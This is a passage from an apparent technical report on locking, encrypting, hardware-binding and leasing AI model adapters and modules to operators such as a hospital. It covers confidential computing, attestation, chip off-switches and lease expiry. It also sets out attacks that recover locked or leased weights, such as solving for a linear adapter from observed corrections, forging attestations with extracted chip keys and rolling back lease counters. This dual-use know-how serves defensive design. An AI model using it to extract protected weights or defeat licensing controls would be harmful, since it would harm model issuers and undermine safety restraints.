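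Removing four patterns from each table ruined the text predictions of GPT-2 and the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3. With four removed, Sana, an image generator with 0.6 billion weights, still produced recognisable dogs and aeroplanes, which disappeared only when Ahn and colleagues removed 16. A developer therefore cannot assume that removing the number of patterns that locks one model will lock another.

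The test of recovery by fine-tuning used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator with roughly 0.9 billion weights in its main network. The scores below measure how well a picture matches its caption. The original model scored 0.267.

| Training images | Four patterns removed | 64 patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.169 |
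| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.187 |

With four patterns missing, one training pass through 100,000 images recovered about three-quarters of the lost score. With 64 missing, it recovered about two-fifths, but the stronger lock made the part of the model that the researchers timed on a smartphone run 28 per cent slower for authorised users. NNSplitter, an older method, changed only 2,295 weights, and training on 1,000 images brought the score all the way back to 0.267. When a scheme works by withholding values, a very small key may mean that there is little to relearn.

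Ahn and colleagues tried another attack that compares many adapters made for one base model to work out the weights they share. The attack's estimates stayed far from the original weights. Ahn and colleagues did not report a fine-tuning attack on the language models, which matter more for the hospital. An operator would not need such an attack for Llama 3, since the original weights are already public. LoREnc can control access to a model only if its developer has never released the full weights.

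### Scrambling the calculation

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) leaves the stored weights readable and scrambles the model's internal state just before it produces the next word. The scrambling reorders the numbers in that state, flips some of their signs and reflects them, all in ways that are easy to undo. General, programming and mathematical use each have a separate key, and the server uses a secret to produce a new scramble for each request. A user with the right key gets normal text, and anyone else gets a marker indicating that access is blocked.

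Khan tested models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. The right key unlocked its intended use at least 91 per cent of the time, and a wrong key unlocked it at most 10 per cent of the time. The tests of answer quality had only about 20 items each, and the scrambling code slowed the models by about 40 per cent. Khan tried no recovery attacks and assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling code. That assumption is reasonable on a provider's server, but on the hospital's own machine the administrator could delete the scrambling step, which would leave a model trained to expect a password in the prompt.

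LLA puts the unscrambling step into the processor. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, lock a finished model at a single feed-forward block, choosing neurons that have an unusually large effect on the output. Leaving aside a preliminary reordering, the locked calculation is

*y* = *a R K* (*K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*W*)

Here *a* is the list of values coming from the neurons and *W* is the next table of weights. The operator receives the part in brackets as one table. A circuit in the accelerator performs the secret shuffle *K*, and *R* blends the neurons together. *K* and *K*ᵀ cancel, as do *R* and *R*ᵀ, so the right shuffle gives the original output *aW* and a wrong one sends values to the wrong places. Without *R*, an attacker could find the few neurons that matter most, put those in order and ignore the rest.

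The circuit shuffles neurons in groups of 16, using 56 switches per group, or 3.5 bits of key per neuron. Locking 2,048 neurons requires a key of 7,168 bits (896 bytes) and adds less than 0.1 per cent to the computation. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested four language models with between four and eight billion weights, and all became unusable with a wrong key.

The strongest attack tested used a working copy of the model and adjusted a guess at the shuffle until the outputs matched as closely as possible. In two hours on a workstation, it restored at most 86 per cent of the neurons to their places when the lock covered 256 of them, and at most 38 per cent when it covered 8,192. For a simpler lock, which flips signs instead of shuffling, the entire key was recovered on one model. The result for shuffling is encouraging, although two hours is a short time compared with the years an operator will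 have the model.

Li, Zhao and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power could train a substitute for the whole locked block to imitate the original. The attacker would have to replace only that block, since the rest of the model isn't locked. A hospital with a valid licence would have a working model to copy from.

### Hard to guess and hard to do without

Key length only shows how hard a key is to guess blindly, so a 7,168-bit key is not necessarily stronger than the 256-bit keys in ordinary encryption. With a good cipher, nobody knows a method much better than guessing, and a nearly correct key is as useless as a random one. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to break the standard ciphers, but none of the schemes in this section has had that scrutiny. Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance to known attacks, Khan says the method provides access control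 and not cryptographic secrecy, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security.

Related schemes have a poor record. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes many of them as heuristic combinations of algebraic tricks. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) recovered model weights that one scheme had tried to protect by shuffling. Even an enormous number of possible orders gives little protection if an attacker can work out the right one piece by piece.

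A fair test must also assume that the attacker knows the method. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) adopts this assumption, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, for model locking. AdaLoc's tests meet it only partly, because the attacker knows the model's design but doesn't use the rule for choosing the key.

AdaLoc and LoREnc could encrypt the values they withhold with a standard cipher. The operator would then have no realistic chance of decrypting them, but might still train other values that work. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites an estimate that cracking a multi-layer network might take a supercomputer millions of years. The fine-tuning tests are a better guide to how hard it would be to rebuild a working model, since that doesn't require recovering the original values.

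With Tiered Language Models, the operator receives the private material itself, rearranged so that it should be unreadable without the key. If someone finds a way to work out the swaps years from now, that method will work on every copy already downloaded, and the developer will be unable to fix them. A detachable module that the issuer never sent does not carry this risk. That seems a strong reason to prefer the module for dangerous knowledge, even though its file is thousands of times larger than the key.

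### Copying a key

A short key fits in a chip's protected storage, and the issuer can send it over a slow connection and renew it without resending the model. But it is also easy to steal. At its smallest, the key to a model with 100 billion weights would fit in an email attachment, and it works for anyone who has downloaded the public file.

The thief may not need the key file. El Feghali and colleagues' software physically moves the swapped weights in memory when a user applies the key. As with a merged adapter, an administrator who can read that memory could compare it with the released file to list every swap or read off the values that AdaLoc restores. The completed weights therefore need the same protection as the key.

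LLA avoids this by leaving the weights scrambled and doing the shuffle in a circuit, but it still depends on *K* staying secret. Anyone who learns *K* can cancel the lock by multiplying *K* into the released table once, and can then run the model on an ordinary processor.

Replacing a stolen key is hardest for a Tiered Language Model. The developer chooses the key before pretraining, so a new key requires training a new model, and the old key still unlocks every copy of the old one. LLA locks a model after training, so a developer could give each customer a differently shuffled copy, and a key stolen from one customer would not unlock another's. But the thief could still unlock that customer's copy and distribute the whole model.

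## Encrypting the artifact and binding it to hardware

Anyone who can read an adapter, detachable module or swap list can use it. An issuer that leases one to a hospital therefore has to deliver it without letting anyone there see it. The usual approach is to encrypt it and give the key to a processor in the hospital but not to the staff. The computer industry calls this confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* cites an industry consortium that defines it as protecting data in use by computing inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE), and that lists running AI models among its key uses.

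### The key-release protocol

Suppose a developer leases the hospital a module for children's doses. Getting it to work on the hospital's server takes seven steps.

1. The developer encrypts the module with a random data key. The standard method, AES-GCM, also produces a short tag, and decryption fails if anybody has changed even one bit of the file.
2. The developer encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key that stays in the issuer's key service. The wrapped key can travel with the file. To change the master key later, the issuer re-encrypts 32 bytes instead of the whole module.
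3. The hospital's server starts a TEE, and the machine measures each piece of software before running it.
4. The TEE asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that the service uses only once. The TEE also creates a pair of transport keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public one, but only this TEE can decrypt it. The processor then signs a statement containing the measurement, the challenge and the public transport key.
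5. The service checks the signature and compares the statement with its policy.
6. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the public transport key and sends it.
7. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the module in protected memory.

The measurement in step 3 is a running fingerprint. If *c*ᵢ is the next piece of software to load, the machine computes

*m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *c*ᵢ)

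where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short number in such a way that nobody can find other data with the same result. A change to any piece therefore changes the final number. If an administrator adds a program that copies the module to disk, the measurement no longer matches and the service withholds the key. The same sensitivity locked out the Google server whose boot menu had changed.

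Each part of the signed statement blocks a different attack. The measurement identifies the software requesting the data key, and the challenge rules out replayed evidence. The transport key stops an administrator from forwarding evidence from a genuine TEE and having the data key delivered to a different computer.

Cryptography protects the module through step 6, and the mathematics is as reliable as anything in computer security. From step 7 on, the module is held in decrypted form inside a machine the hospital owns, and its secrecy depends on the chip and on the software the issuer approved.

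### NVIDIA's architecture

NVIDIA has published a reference architecture that follows this sequence for whole models, and an issuer could use it for an artifact with little change. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires fresh evidence about the processor, the GPU, the software image, the launch settings and the firmware. If any of this evidence or the verifier's own reference data fails to match, the system must withhold the key. It must also log every key release without recording prompts, answers, weights or keys.

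The protected software runs as a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the host computer cannot read. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the model provider controls its software image, which contains the program that runs the model, the attestation software and little else. The hospital's own applications connect to the virtual machine through a single, limited network connection.

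The hospital also has to place a good deal of trust in this arrangement, since its administrators cannot inspect the software while it processes patient records. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or an application that logs what users type. The parties are supposed to address these risks beforehand by agreeing on signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules, and a hospital might also ask for a source code review.

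The issuer also takes risks. NVIDIA's list of exclusions includes bugs in the model-running program and a compromised administrator at the key service. Attestation would still succeed in either case. A program with a flaw that leaks memory has a valid measurement if the issuer approved that version, and a corrupt administrator can approve a different version.

Confidential computing doesn't prevent an operator from denying service, so the hospital can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the protected software. If that software contains a capability module, the hospital would only deprive itself of the capability. But the hospital might want to run the model without a refusal adapter, so the base model has to be inside the protected machine as well.

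Until recently, scale was a serious limitation. Ansari's April 2026 review, relying on earlier work, states that GPU confidential computing does not yet support several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its container version of confidential computing list a multi-GPU mode for the H100. Training a frontier model would remain out of reach because it takes thousands of chips, but a hospital running a moderately sized model needs only one or a few.

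### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard for almost exactly the hospital's situation. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) lets a model's builder specify where and when someone else's machine may decrypt the weights. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a response both to firms fine-tuning open models on private data and to AI laboratories' customers insisting on running valuable models on their own infrastructure. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer," whereas existing systems protect the customer from the model.

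The exchange works as described above, with a key broker as the key service. The broker verifies the chain of certificates behind the chip's signature and checks that no certificate has been revoked and that the evidence is fresh. It can require evidence from the GPU as well as the processor.

Siddique also wrote the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, in which an enterprise wants an AI agent to answer questions about its internal records. The enterprise keeps the records and runs the model, and the provider wants only an approved serving program to be able to use the weights. Siddique stores the release conditions alongside the model, readable by both sides, and notes that the arrangement has to handle software updates and expired permissions.

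OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in the Azure and Google clouds. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The matching builds suggest that an outsider can reproduce the software, but they don't show much about whether it is secure.

The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the protected workload together in one ordinary Python program, using made-up evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. A hospital or regulator could run the suite to confirm that the code follows the protocol's rules, but it would have to test a particular server to learn whether that server protects the weights.

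The standard also has a limit in that, as Pogorelec reports, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. Better testing won't remove this limit. OPAQUE points to the published research on such attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The specification is still a developer preview, so some of this may change, but every protocol of this kind depends on the chip's key staying secret.

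### CryptoTensors

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower problem: how to format the encrypted file. Developers commonly distribute weights in a format called Safetensors. A Safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. Encrypting the whole file would hide the header and break software that uses it to load one table at a time.

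CryptoTensors leaves the header readable but signs it, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. It encrypts each table with its own data key, wraps those keys with a master key and stores the wrapped keys in the header. The header also contains two policies, one that the program loading the model checks on the user's machine and one that the remote key service checks before it releases anything.

The format suits an artifact because the developer can choose which tables to encrypt. A company could ship an unencrypted base model with an encrypted adapter and load both with the same software. Encryption adds about a quarter of a kilobyte per table, or 178 kilobytes for a model with 32 billion weights.

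A fully encrypted model with eight billion weights took 24.7 seconds to load through PyTorch, a common AI programming library, compared with 0.4 seconds for the unencrypted file. Decryption accounted for little of the delay. For one table of about 300 megabytes, it took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data took nearly all the rest. The hospital would face this delay only once, at start-up, and an adapter should load faster because it is far smaller than a whole model.

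In their threat model, Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the entire file but none of the keys. They treat the key service as trustworthy and leave its protection and the distribution of keys out of scope. Assuming the attacker has no keys is reasonable for a stranger who downloads the file or a thief who steals a disk, but not for the hospital, which receives the key as an authorised user.

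After decrypting a table, the software keeps the readable version in memory to save time. The format works with an ordinary Python installation and doesn't require that memory to be inside a TEE. The policy that the loader checks locally also gives little protection, because an administrator can rewrite the loader. The remote service sends the master key itself, so an issuer that used one master key for several customers would give each customer the key to the others' files. CryptoTensors could handle the first two steps of the protocol very well, but the issuer would have to require a TEE for the remaining five.

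### A built example with the adapter inside and the model outside

PKUS, Cai and colleagues' system for renting out professional knowledge, gives each knowledge owner a separate TEE on the server's processor and leaves the base model on an ordinary GPU that the operator controls. The TEE includes a fingerprint of the agreed usage policy in its attestation, so the owner can check both the policy and the software.

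When a query reaches a layer with an adapter, the GPU sends its internal state, *x*, to the TEE. The TEE computes the adapter's correction and sends it back, and the GPU adds it to its own result. If several owners contribute, PKUS averages their corrections. Suspending one owner's knowledge means leaving that owner's corrections out of the average, and destroying it means erasing that owner's TEE. Neither requires moving or retraining the base model.

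Cai and colleagues tested the averaging by dividing a training set of film reviews among four hypothetical owners. With GPT-2 Large, a single owner's adapter classified 78.0 per cent of reviews correctly on average, and all four combined classified 93.8 per cent correctly. An operator who lost three of the four leases would have a noticeably worse but still usable product.

Requests to GPT-2 Large took an average of 12.0 seconds across three tasks, 69 per cent longer than the 7.1 seconds they took on the GPU alone. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the increase was 59 per cent. Most of the engineering went into reducing traffic between the GPU and the TEE. Cai and colleagues pruned between 61 and 80 per cent of each adapter's weights without a clear loss of accuracy, and grouped many small messages into a few large ones. An intermediate version that overlapped the work but did not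 group messages took 124 seconds on a task that the full system finished in 10.4 seconds. This was slower than running everything on the processor.

The researchers put less effort into evaluating security. They compare PKUS with cryptographic methods on secrecy, access control, revocation and record-keeping, and argue that hardware isolation keeps the adapters secret, but they do not report attacking the system. An attack test would have been useful because the design sends the adapter's inputs and outputs through hardware that the operator controls.

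### What the operator can work out from outside

An adapter's correction is linear, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed table of numbers:

*y* = *Wx*

Here *W* is the adapter's combined table, *BA*. Suppose the operator cannot see *W* but can see its inputs and outputs. If the input is a one followed by zeros, the output is the first column of *W*. If the one is in second place instead, the output is the second column, and so on. For a table of width *d*, *d* such observations reveal all of *W*.

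The inputs do not have to be this tidy. Any *d* inputs will do if they are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Put them side by side as the columns of a table *X*, put the corresponding outputs in a table *Y*, and

*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹

At width 4,096, the operator needs only 4,096 independent observations. The model produces one for every word fragment it processes, so a text of about 3,000 English words produces about that many. The same text supplies observations for every adapted table at once.

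With real text, an exact copy might take much more text to make, because computers round their results and ordinary sentences produce similar states. But an operator would only need a substitute that is accurate for the kinds of state the hospital's queries produce, and the operator would have recorded those states.

The operator can work out the adapter's weights from enough of the TEE's corrections, even though, as Cai and colleagues emphasise, the TEE returns only corrections and never the weights. Averaging several owners' adapters does not prevent this, because an average of linear tables is also a linear table and the operator can solve for it in the same way. Limiting the number of requests helps little when one long request supplies thousands of observations. If the hospital records the traffic while its lease is valid, it will still be able to reconstruct the adapter after the TEE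 has erased it and the issuer has received a genuine signed confirmation of the erasure.

One possible fix is to shuffle the numbers before the operator sees them, as several systems for private AI computation do. These systems keep the weights encrypted, but because encrypted arithmetic is slow for some parts of the calculation, they reveal the values passed between layers, in random order. Even 100 numbers have about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders, and designers took this as evidence that nobody could use the shuffled values.

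*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can match differently shuffled observations to one another without learning the true order, and can then solve for the weights. The attack recovered close copies of weights from GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, both small models, for about a dollar in queries. The copies had their rows and columns in a different order but performed the same calculation. The attack relied partly on the rounding behaviour of the cryptographic protocols it targeted, so it doesn't transfer directly to a TEE, but it casts doubt on shuffling as a fix.

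The protected area therefore has to hide the values that enter and leave the artifact, as well as the artifact itself. The simplest way to do that is to run the whole model inside the protected area, as NVIDIA's architecture does. The operator then sees only prompts and finished answers. The operator can still use these to train a substitute, but they reveal far less per word than a complete record of the adapter's arithmetic.

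A module with a non-linear step, such as GRAM's blocks of neurons, is harder to solve for. The operator could still train an imitation on the recorded inputs and outputs, and nobody seems to have measured how hard that would be. For ordinary LoRA adapters, the split that made PKUS fast is also its main weakness, and operators have less reason to accept that weakness now that some GPUs can protect a whole model.

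### Weaker ways to tie a model to a machine

Some machines have no TEE, but older methods of binding software to hardware do not need one. In the simplest, the program reads an identifier, such as a serial number, and does not start if it is wrong. But the operator can read the identifier too, and can delete the check or supply the expected answer, so the check does not prove which machine the program is running on. A chip's signature over a fresh challenge is stronger evidence, because producing it requires a key that the operator should not have.

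Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tried to make the model itself depend on the hardware. Some of their methods are "soft" locks, which leave the model usable elsewhere but slower or less accurate. One uses the fact that only some AI chips speed up models from which a developer has removed many of the weights. Training minimises

*L*(*p*₁) + λ(ε − *L*(*p*₂))²

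where *L*(*p*) is the model's error after removing a share *p* of its weights. The first term makes the model work well at the approved share, *p*₁. The other term pushes its error at *p*₂ towards a chosen bad value, ε, and λ sets how much this matters. A user without a suitable chip has to run the model slowly or use a version that fails. By the researchers' own estimate, undoing this costs about as much as fine-tuning the model.

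Their "hard" locks scramble the weights with a key taken from the device. One lock uses the number of clock cycles a GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly. This count has five hexadecimal digits, so it can take at most about a million values. It identifies a type of chip, not an individual one. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, and the RTX A6000, a workstation card, gave the same count.

A better key comes from the random pattern that a chip's memory cells settle into when the power comes on. The pattern differs from chip to chip and has enough randomness for ordinary encryption, and the researchers consider it infeasible to reverse without the device.

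Clifford and colleagues say that none of these mechanisms provides security on its own. They also assume an attacker who has the locked model but not the approved hardware, whereas the hospital has both. Its machine unscrambles the weights whenever it runs the model, and without a TEE an administrator can read them then. Such locks might discourage someone who stole a copy from the hospital, but they offer almost no protection against the hospital itself. A fingerprint that never changes also cannot expire at the end of a lease.

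### Attacks on the hardware

Sealing an artifact in a TEE still leaves the operator in possession of the chip. Ansari mentions Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, which all broke protections in an older design, Intel's SGX. Those attacks worked through software, and manufacturers could fix many such flaws with updates, but attacks on the physical machine are harder to defend against.

Academic teams published three cheap physical attacks in autumn 2025. Battering RAM needs about $50 of parts, and WireTap and TEE.fail each need less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker must be able to open the server and control its software. Battering RAM and WireTap affected machines with an older generation of memory. TEE.fail worked on the newer memory used with current Intel and AMD TEEs, and it exposed signing keys that could be used to forge attestations, including attestations for NVIDIA GPUs. Intel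 and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope for their products, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix.

This is a tolerable answer for a cloud provider's customers, because the provider has guards and locked rooms and little to gain from stealing from its own clients. But the hospital controls its own server room, and it is the party the issuer wants to constrain. Any competent IT department could afford the equipment, so the issuer would be relying on the hospital's good behaviour rather than on the chip.

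A forged attestation defeats the key-release protocol at step 5. Fresh challenges don't prevent this, because whoever has extracted the signing key can sign as many as the issuer sends. The issuer could accept attestations only from processors it had registered in advance, which would make a key taken from any other machine useless. This would not help if the hospital extracted the key from its own registered server. Revoking that server's certificate would stop later key releases, but only after somebody noticed the extraction.

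Protection on the GPU still depends on the processor. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for laboratories that want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, assuming an attacker might spend up to a billion dollars. They note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They want accelerators that can block the host's access on their own and protect their memory against tampering, but warn that chip makers need years to develop such features.

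They also raise a subtler problem: an attacker could combine several individually authorised operations to extract data. The adapter's corrections in PKUS are a mild example, since each one is a legitimate output and only the collection reveals the weights. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in allowing only operations verified not to leak data, alone or together. An organisation could do this without the chip makers' help, though the system may be more complex to build.

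### Hardware built for governance

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are designs for chips that would be built from the start to resist tampering by their owners. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from physical interference. In the more robust version, data going to and from the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the processor can check the chip's work without relying on the chip's own reports.

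The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can later tell that somebody has opened it, or it can respond to tampering by permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking claims about past use. A promise about future use requires disabling the chip, because an owner who no longer minds being caught could otherwise break in and keep using it. Leasing an artifact involves a promise about future use, and an inspector who finds a broken seal after the hospital has obtained a readable copy is too late to prevent the breach.

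A disabling response is risky in a hospital, where a knock during maintenance could trigger it and destroy an expensive machine. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include rare false alarms and an added cost of perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in typical cases.

The versions that are quickest to deploy give the weakest protection. Software can run in existing TEEs, with the problems just described. New firmware, the low-level code inside a chip, is harder for an attacker to replace, but disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment can sometimes bypass the firmware's signature check. Add-on hardware could go into existing servers, for instance in place of the network card, but it may be easier for an attacker to detach. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip gives the best protection and takes longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years,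 and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Ansari's 2026 review gives a broader view of how ready such hardware is, rating 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, and "near-term" ones need only further engineering. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to one. The ratings below are the most relevant to a leased artifact.

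| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting the site | Deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands states with physical access | Requires R&D |
| TEE evidence about what a workload did | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires R&D |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

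The rating for commercial attestation looks cautious, given that NVIDIA documents a complete architecture and OPAQUE reports running the exchange on real chips. Ansari took the more conservative view wherever his sources disagreed, and he was judging attestation as a tool of government rather than a feature of cloud computing. The gap between the two attestation ratings is important because it reflects the difference between a hospital that follows the rules and an operator willing to open the server. No product on the market yet closes that gap.

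How long an issuer would have to wait for better hardware depends on what it is leasing. If a restraint depends on chips that block a model from running without its safeguards, it can be bypassed on any older chip, and a small model will run on a gaming card long after that card has become irrelevant to frontier AI. The issuer of a capability module, however, can require the new hardware in its release policy as soon as the first chips are on sale, and older chips will never receive the key.

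## Leasing and revoking the artifact

If the issuer learns that the hospital's dosing module gives dangerous advice, it can order the hospital's server to stop using the module, or it can decline to renew the lease and wait for it to expire. The order could take effect sooner, but it has to pass through the hospital's network, where the hospital can block it.

Cai and colleagues' PKUS relies partly on erasure requests from the owner. The TEE erases an adapter only after it receives the owner's signed request, which travels through the operator's machine. If the operator discards the request, the owner can tell from the missing confirmation that something is wrong, but the adapter keeps working until its permission expires, or indefinitely if the owner set no expiry date.

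NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* includes an "emergency disablement", which stops the release of keys. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, however, the server receives the key at launch, before it starts answering requests. Stopping key release would prevent the next launch, but by itself it would not affect a model already running, and a hospital can leave a server on for months.

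A leased module stops working unless it receives regular renewal messages, so a hospital cannot avoid expiry by disconnecting it from the network. The lease also expires on machines the issuer cannot find. Petrie based his chip off-switch on expiry because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown location.

### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout an AI chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

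1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and blocks its operation.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it out of the chip. The chip's owner forwards the number to whoever authorises use.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuitry. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
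5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its operation until another valid licence arrives.

The owner can read, delay or discard the messages, but cannot produce an allowance by doing so. The main version of the block also holds no secret for an attacker to extract, because it checks licences with a public key, which cannot sign them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the operations they control.

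No one has built such a chip, and its controls would apply to everything it computes rather than to one artifact. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular model weights. In the meantime, software inside a TEE can follow the same steps for an adapter or module, but an attacker would have to defeat only one program instead of thousands of circuits.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest does roughly this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's article, the protected program must renew its authorisation within a configured interval or stop serving the model and wipe its key. Pogorelec reports that the builder can withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. Refusing renewal ends access even if the customer blocks every message.

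### Time limits and usage limits

A lease can expire after a set time or a set amount of use. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed an earlier off-switch that existing chips might get through a firmware update. It measures use in clock cycles, and its example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip can count its own cycles without an outside clock, but an attacker might interfere with the meter. Petrie therefore proposes comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

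The natural way to measure an artifact's use is to count queries. A query limit caps how much the hospital can get from the module, but not how long it can keep using it. At 500 queries a day, an allowance of 10,000 lasts 20 days. If the hospital learns that the issuer will not renew and cuts back to 20 a day, the same allowance lasts 500 days. A time limit ends access on schedule but allows as many queries as the hospital's hardware can handle before then. An issuer worried about both dangerous advice and copying can set both limits and end the lease when either is reached.

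A time limit requires a clock that the operator cannot change. An ordinary program gets the time from the operating system, whose clock the hospital's administrator can set back. One solution is to run the lease for 24 hours from the moment the TEE generated its random number, which the TEE can measure with a counter in the processor instead of checking the date. If the administrator delays the licence on its way to the TEE, the hospital loses that much time from the lease.

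The TEE still needs a counter that the host computer cannot slow, reset or pause. A counter that runs 5 per cent slow would stretch a 24-hour lease to more than 25 hours. If the counter stopped whenever the administrator suspended the machine, the hospital could save its lease for later. The Agentic AI Foundation's article calls for "a suitable time source", so deployment teams have to decide what qualifies on each kind of hardware.

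### Old licences and restored states

The operator might also try to reuse a licence. The embedded off-switch prevents this because each licence works only for the random number that the block has just generated. With 128 random bits, the chance of a repeat is negligible even after trillions of licences. In Petrie's firmware design, each licence instead names one chip and has a serial number. The chip stores the highest serial number it has used and accepts only higher ones.

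The chip has to store the highest number somewhere, and an operator who can write to that storage can copy its contents before using a licence and restore them afterwards. The chip then accepts the same licence again. Signing the stored number doesn't help, because the old number has a valid signature too.

TEEs have this weakness whenever they save anything to an ordinary disk. *Chimera* (2026) notes that current TEEs do not guarantee that a program resumes in the state in which it stopped. *Rollbaccine* (2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten password attempts and keeps the count on disk. An attacker crashes the TEE, restores the disk to a point before the count went up, and restarts. To the program this looks like an ordinary crash, so the attacker gets unlimited guesses. A hospital could get past a limit of 10,000 queries in the same way. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledged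 this flaw in their 2018 design.

The usual defence against restoring an old lease record is a monotonic counter, which hardware can increase but never decrease or reset. Suppose the counter is at 41. Before saving a new lease record, the TEE raises the counter to 42 and includes that number in the encrypted record. If the operator restores the previous record, which contains 41, the numbers don't match and the TEE stops. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) uses this check in Keyfort, a design for small connected devices. Keyfort also protects against cloning, in which an operator runs two copies of one saved state to use the same allowance twice.

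Suitable counters are scarce. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in Intel's SGX and in separate security chips were too slow and wore out too soon, and favours a protected counter found in some flash storage. Petrie's firmware design could record licences by permanently burning tiny fuses in the chip, but he estimates that only tens or hundreds may be free. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses over five years allow a new licence only every 18 days. Daily licences over the same period would need about 2,000 fuses, which Petrie proposes adding to some of the security blocks in his later design.

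The alternative is not to save the allowance, so that the operator has no old one to restore. The embedded off-switch loses its allowance when the power goes out, and PKUS starts every TEE from the same blank state. But a restart then cancels the rest of the lease. If the hospital has a brief power cut while the issuer's server is down, the module stays off until the server is back, even if the lease had 20 hours left.

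An operator might also reinstall an older approved version of the software with a known flaw and use the flaw to read the module. For firmware, Petrie proposes that the chip store a minimum version number that can be raised but never lowered. An issuer that releases keys only to approved software can instead remove the old version from its approved list. NVIDIA advises keeping the values needed to reverse an update, which is sensible in case the update fails, but the issuer has to remove them once it knows the old version is unsafe.

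### What happens in memory at expiry

When the lease ends, the TEE holds both the key and the decrypted module. Wiping the key prevents the server from opening the encrypted file again, but the running program no longer needs that file. The program must also overwrite the module's weights and any working copies in CPU and GPU memory. If it merged an adapter into the base model, it must restore the original weights or wipe the merged ones.

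Erasing memory reliably takes some care because compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, often remove code that seems to have no effect, such as code that overwrites data the program will never read again. Cai and colleagues wrote PKUS's erasure routine, which clears the adapters, policy tables and intermediate results, so that the compiler cannot remove it. The routine is part of the software that the TEE measures, so an operator who removed it would fail attestation.

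The Weight Custody Manifest's reference software gives less assurance. The Agentic AI Foundation's article warns that a Python program changing its own status to "expired" does not prove that the memory is clear. NVIDIA's architecture cleans up temporary readable files at shutdown. An issuer using it for leases would need the same clean-up when the lease expires, even if the server keeps running.

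### A 24-hour lease with six hours' grace

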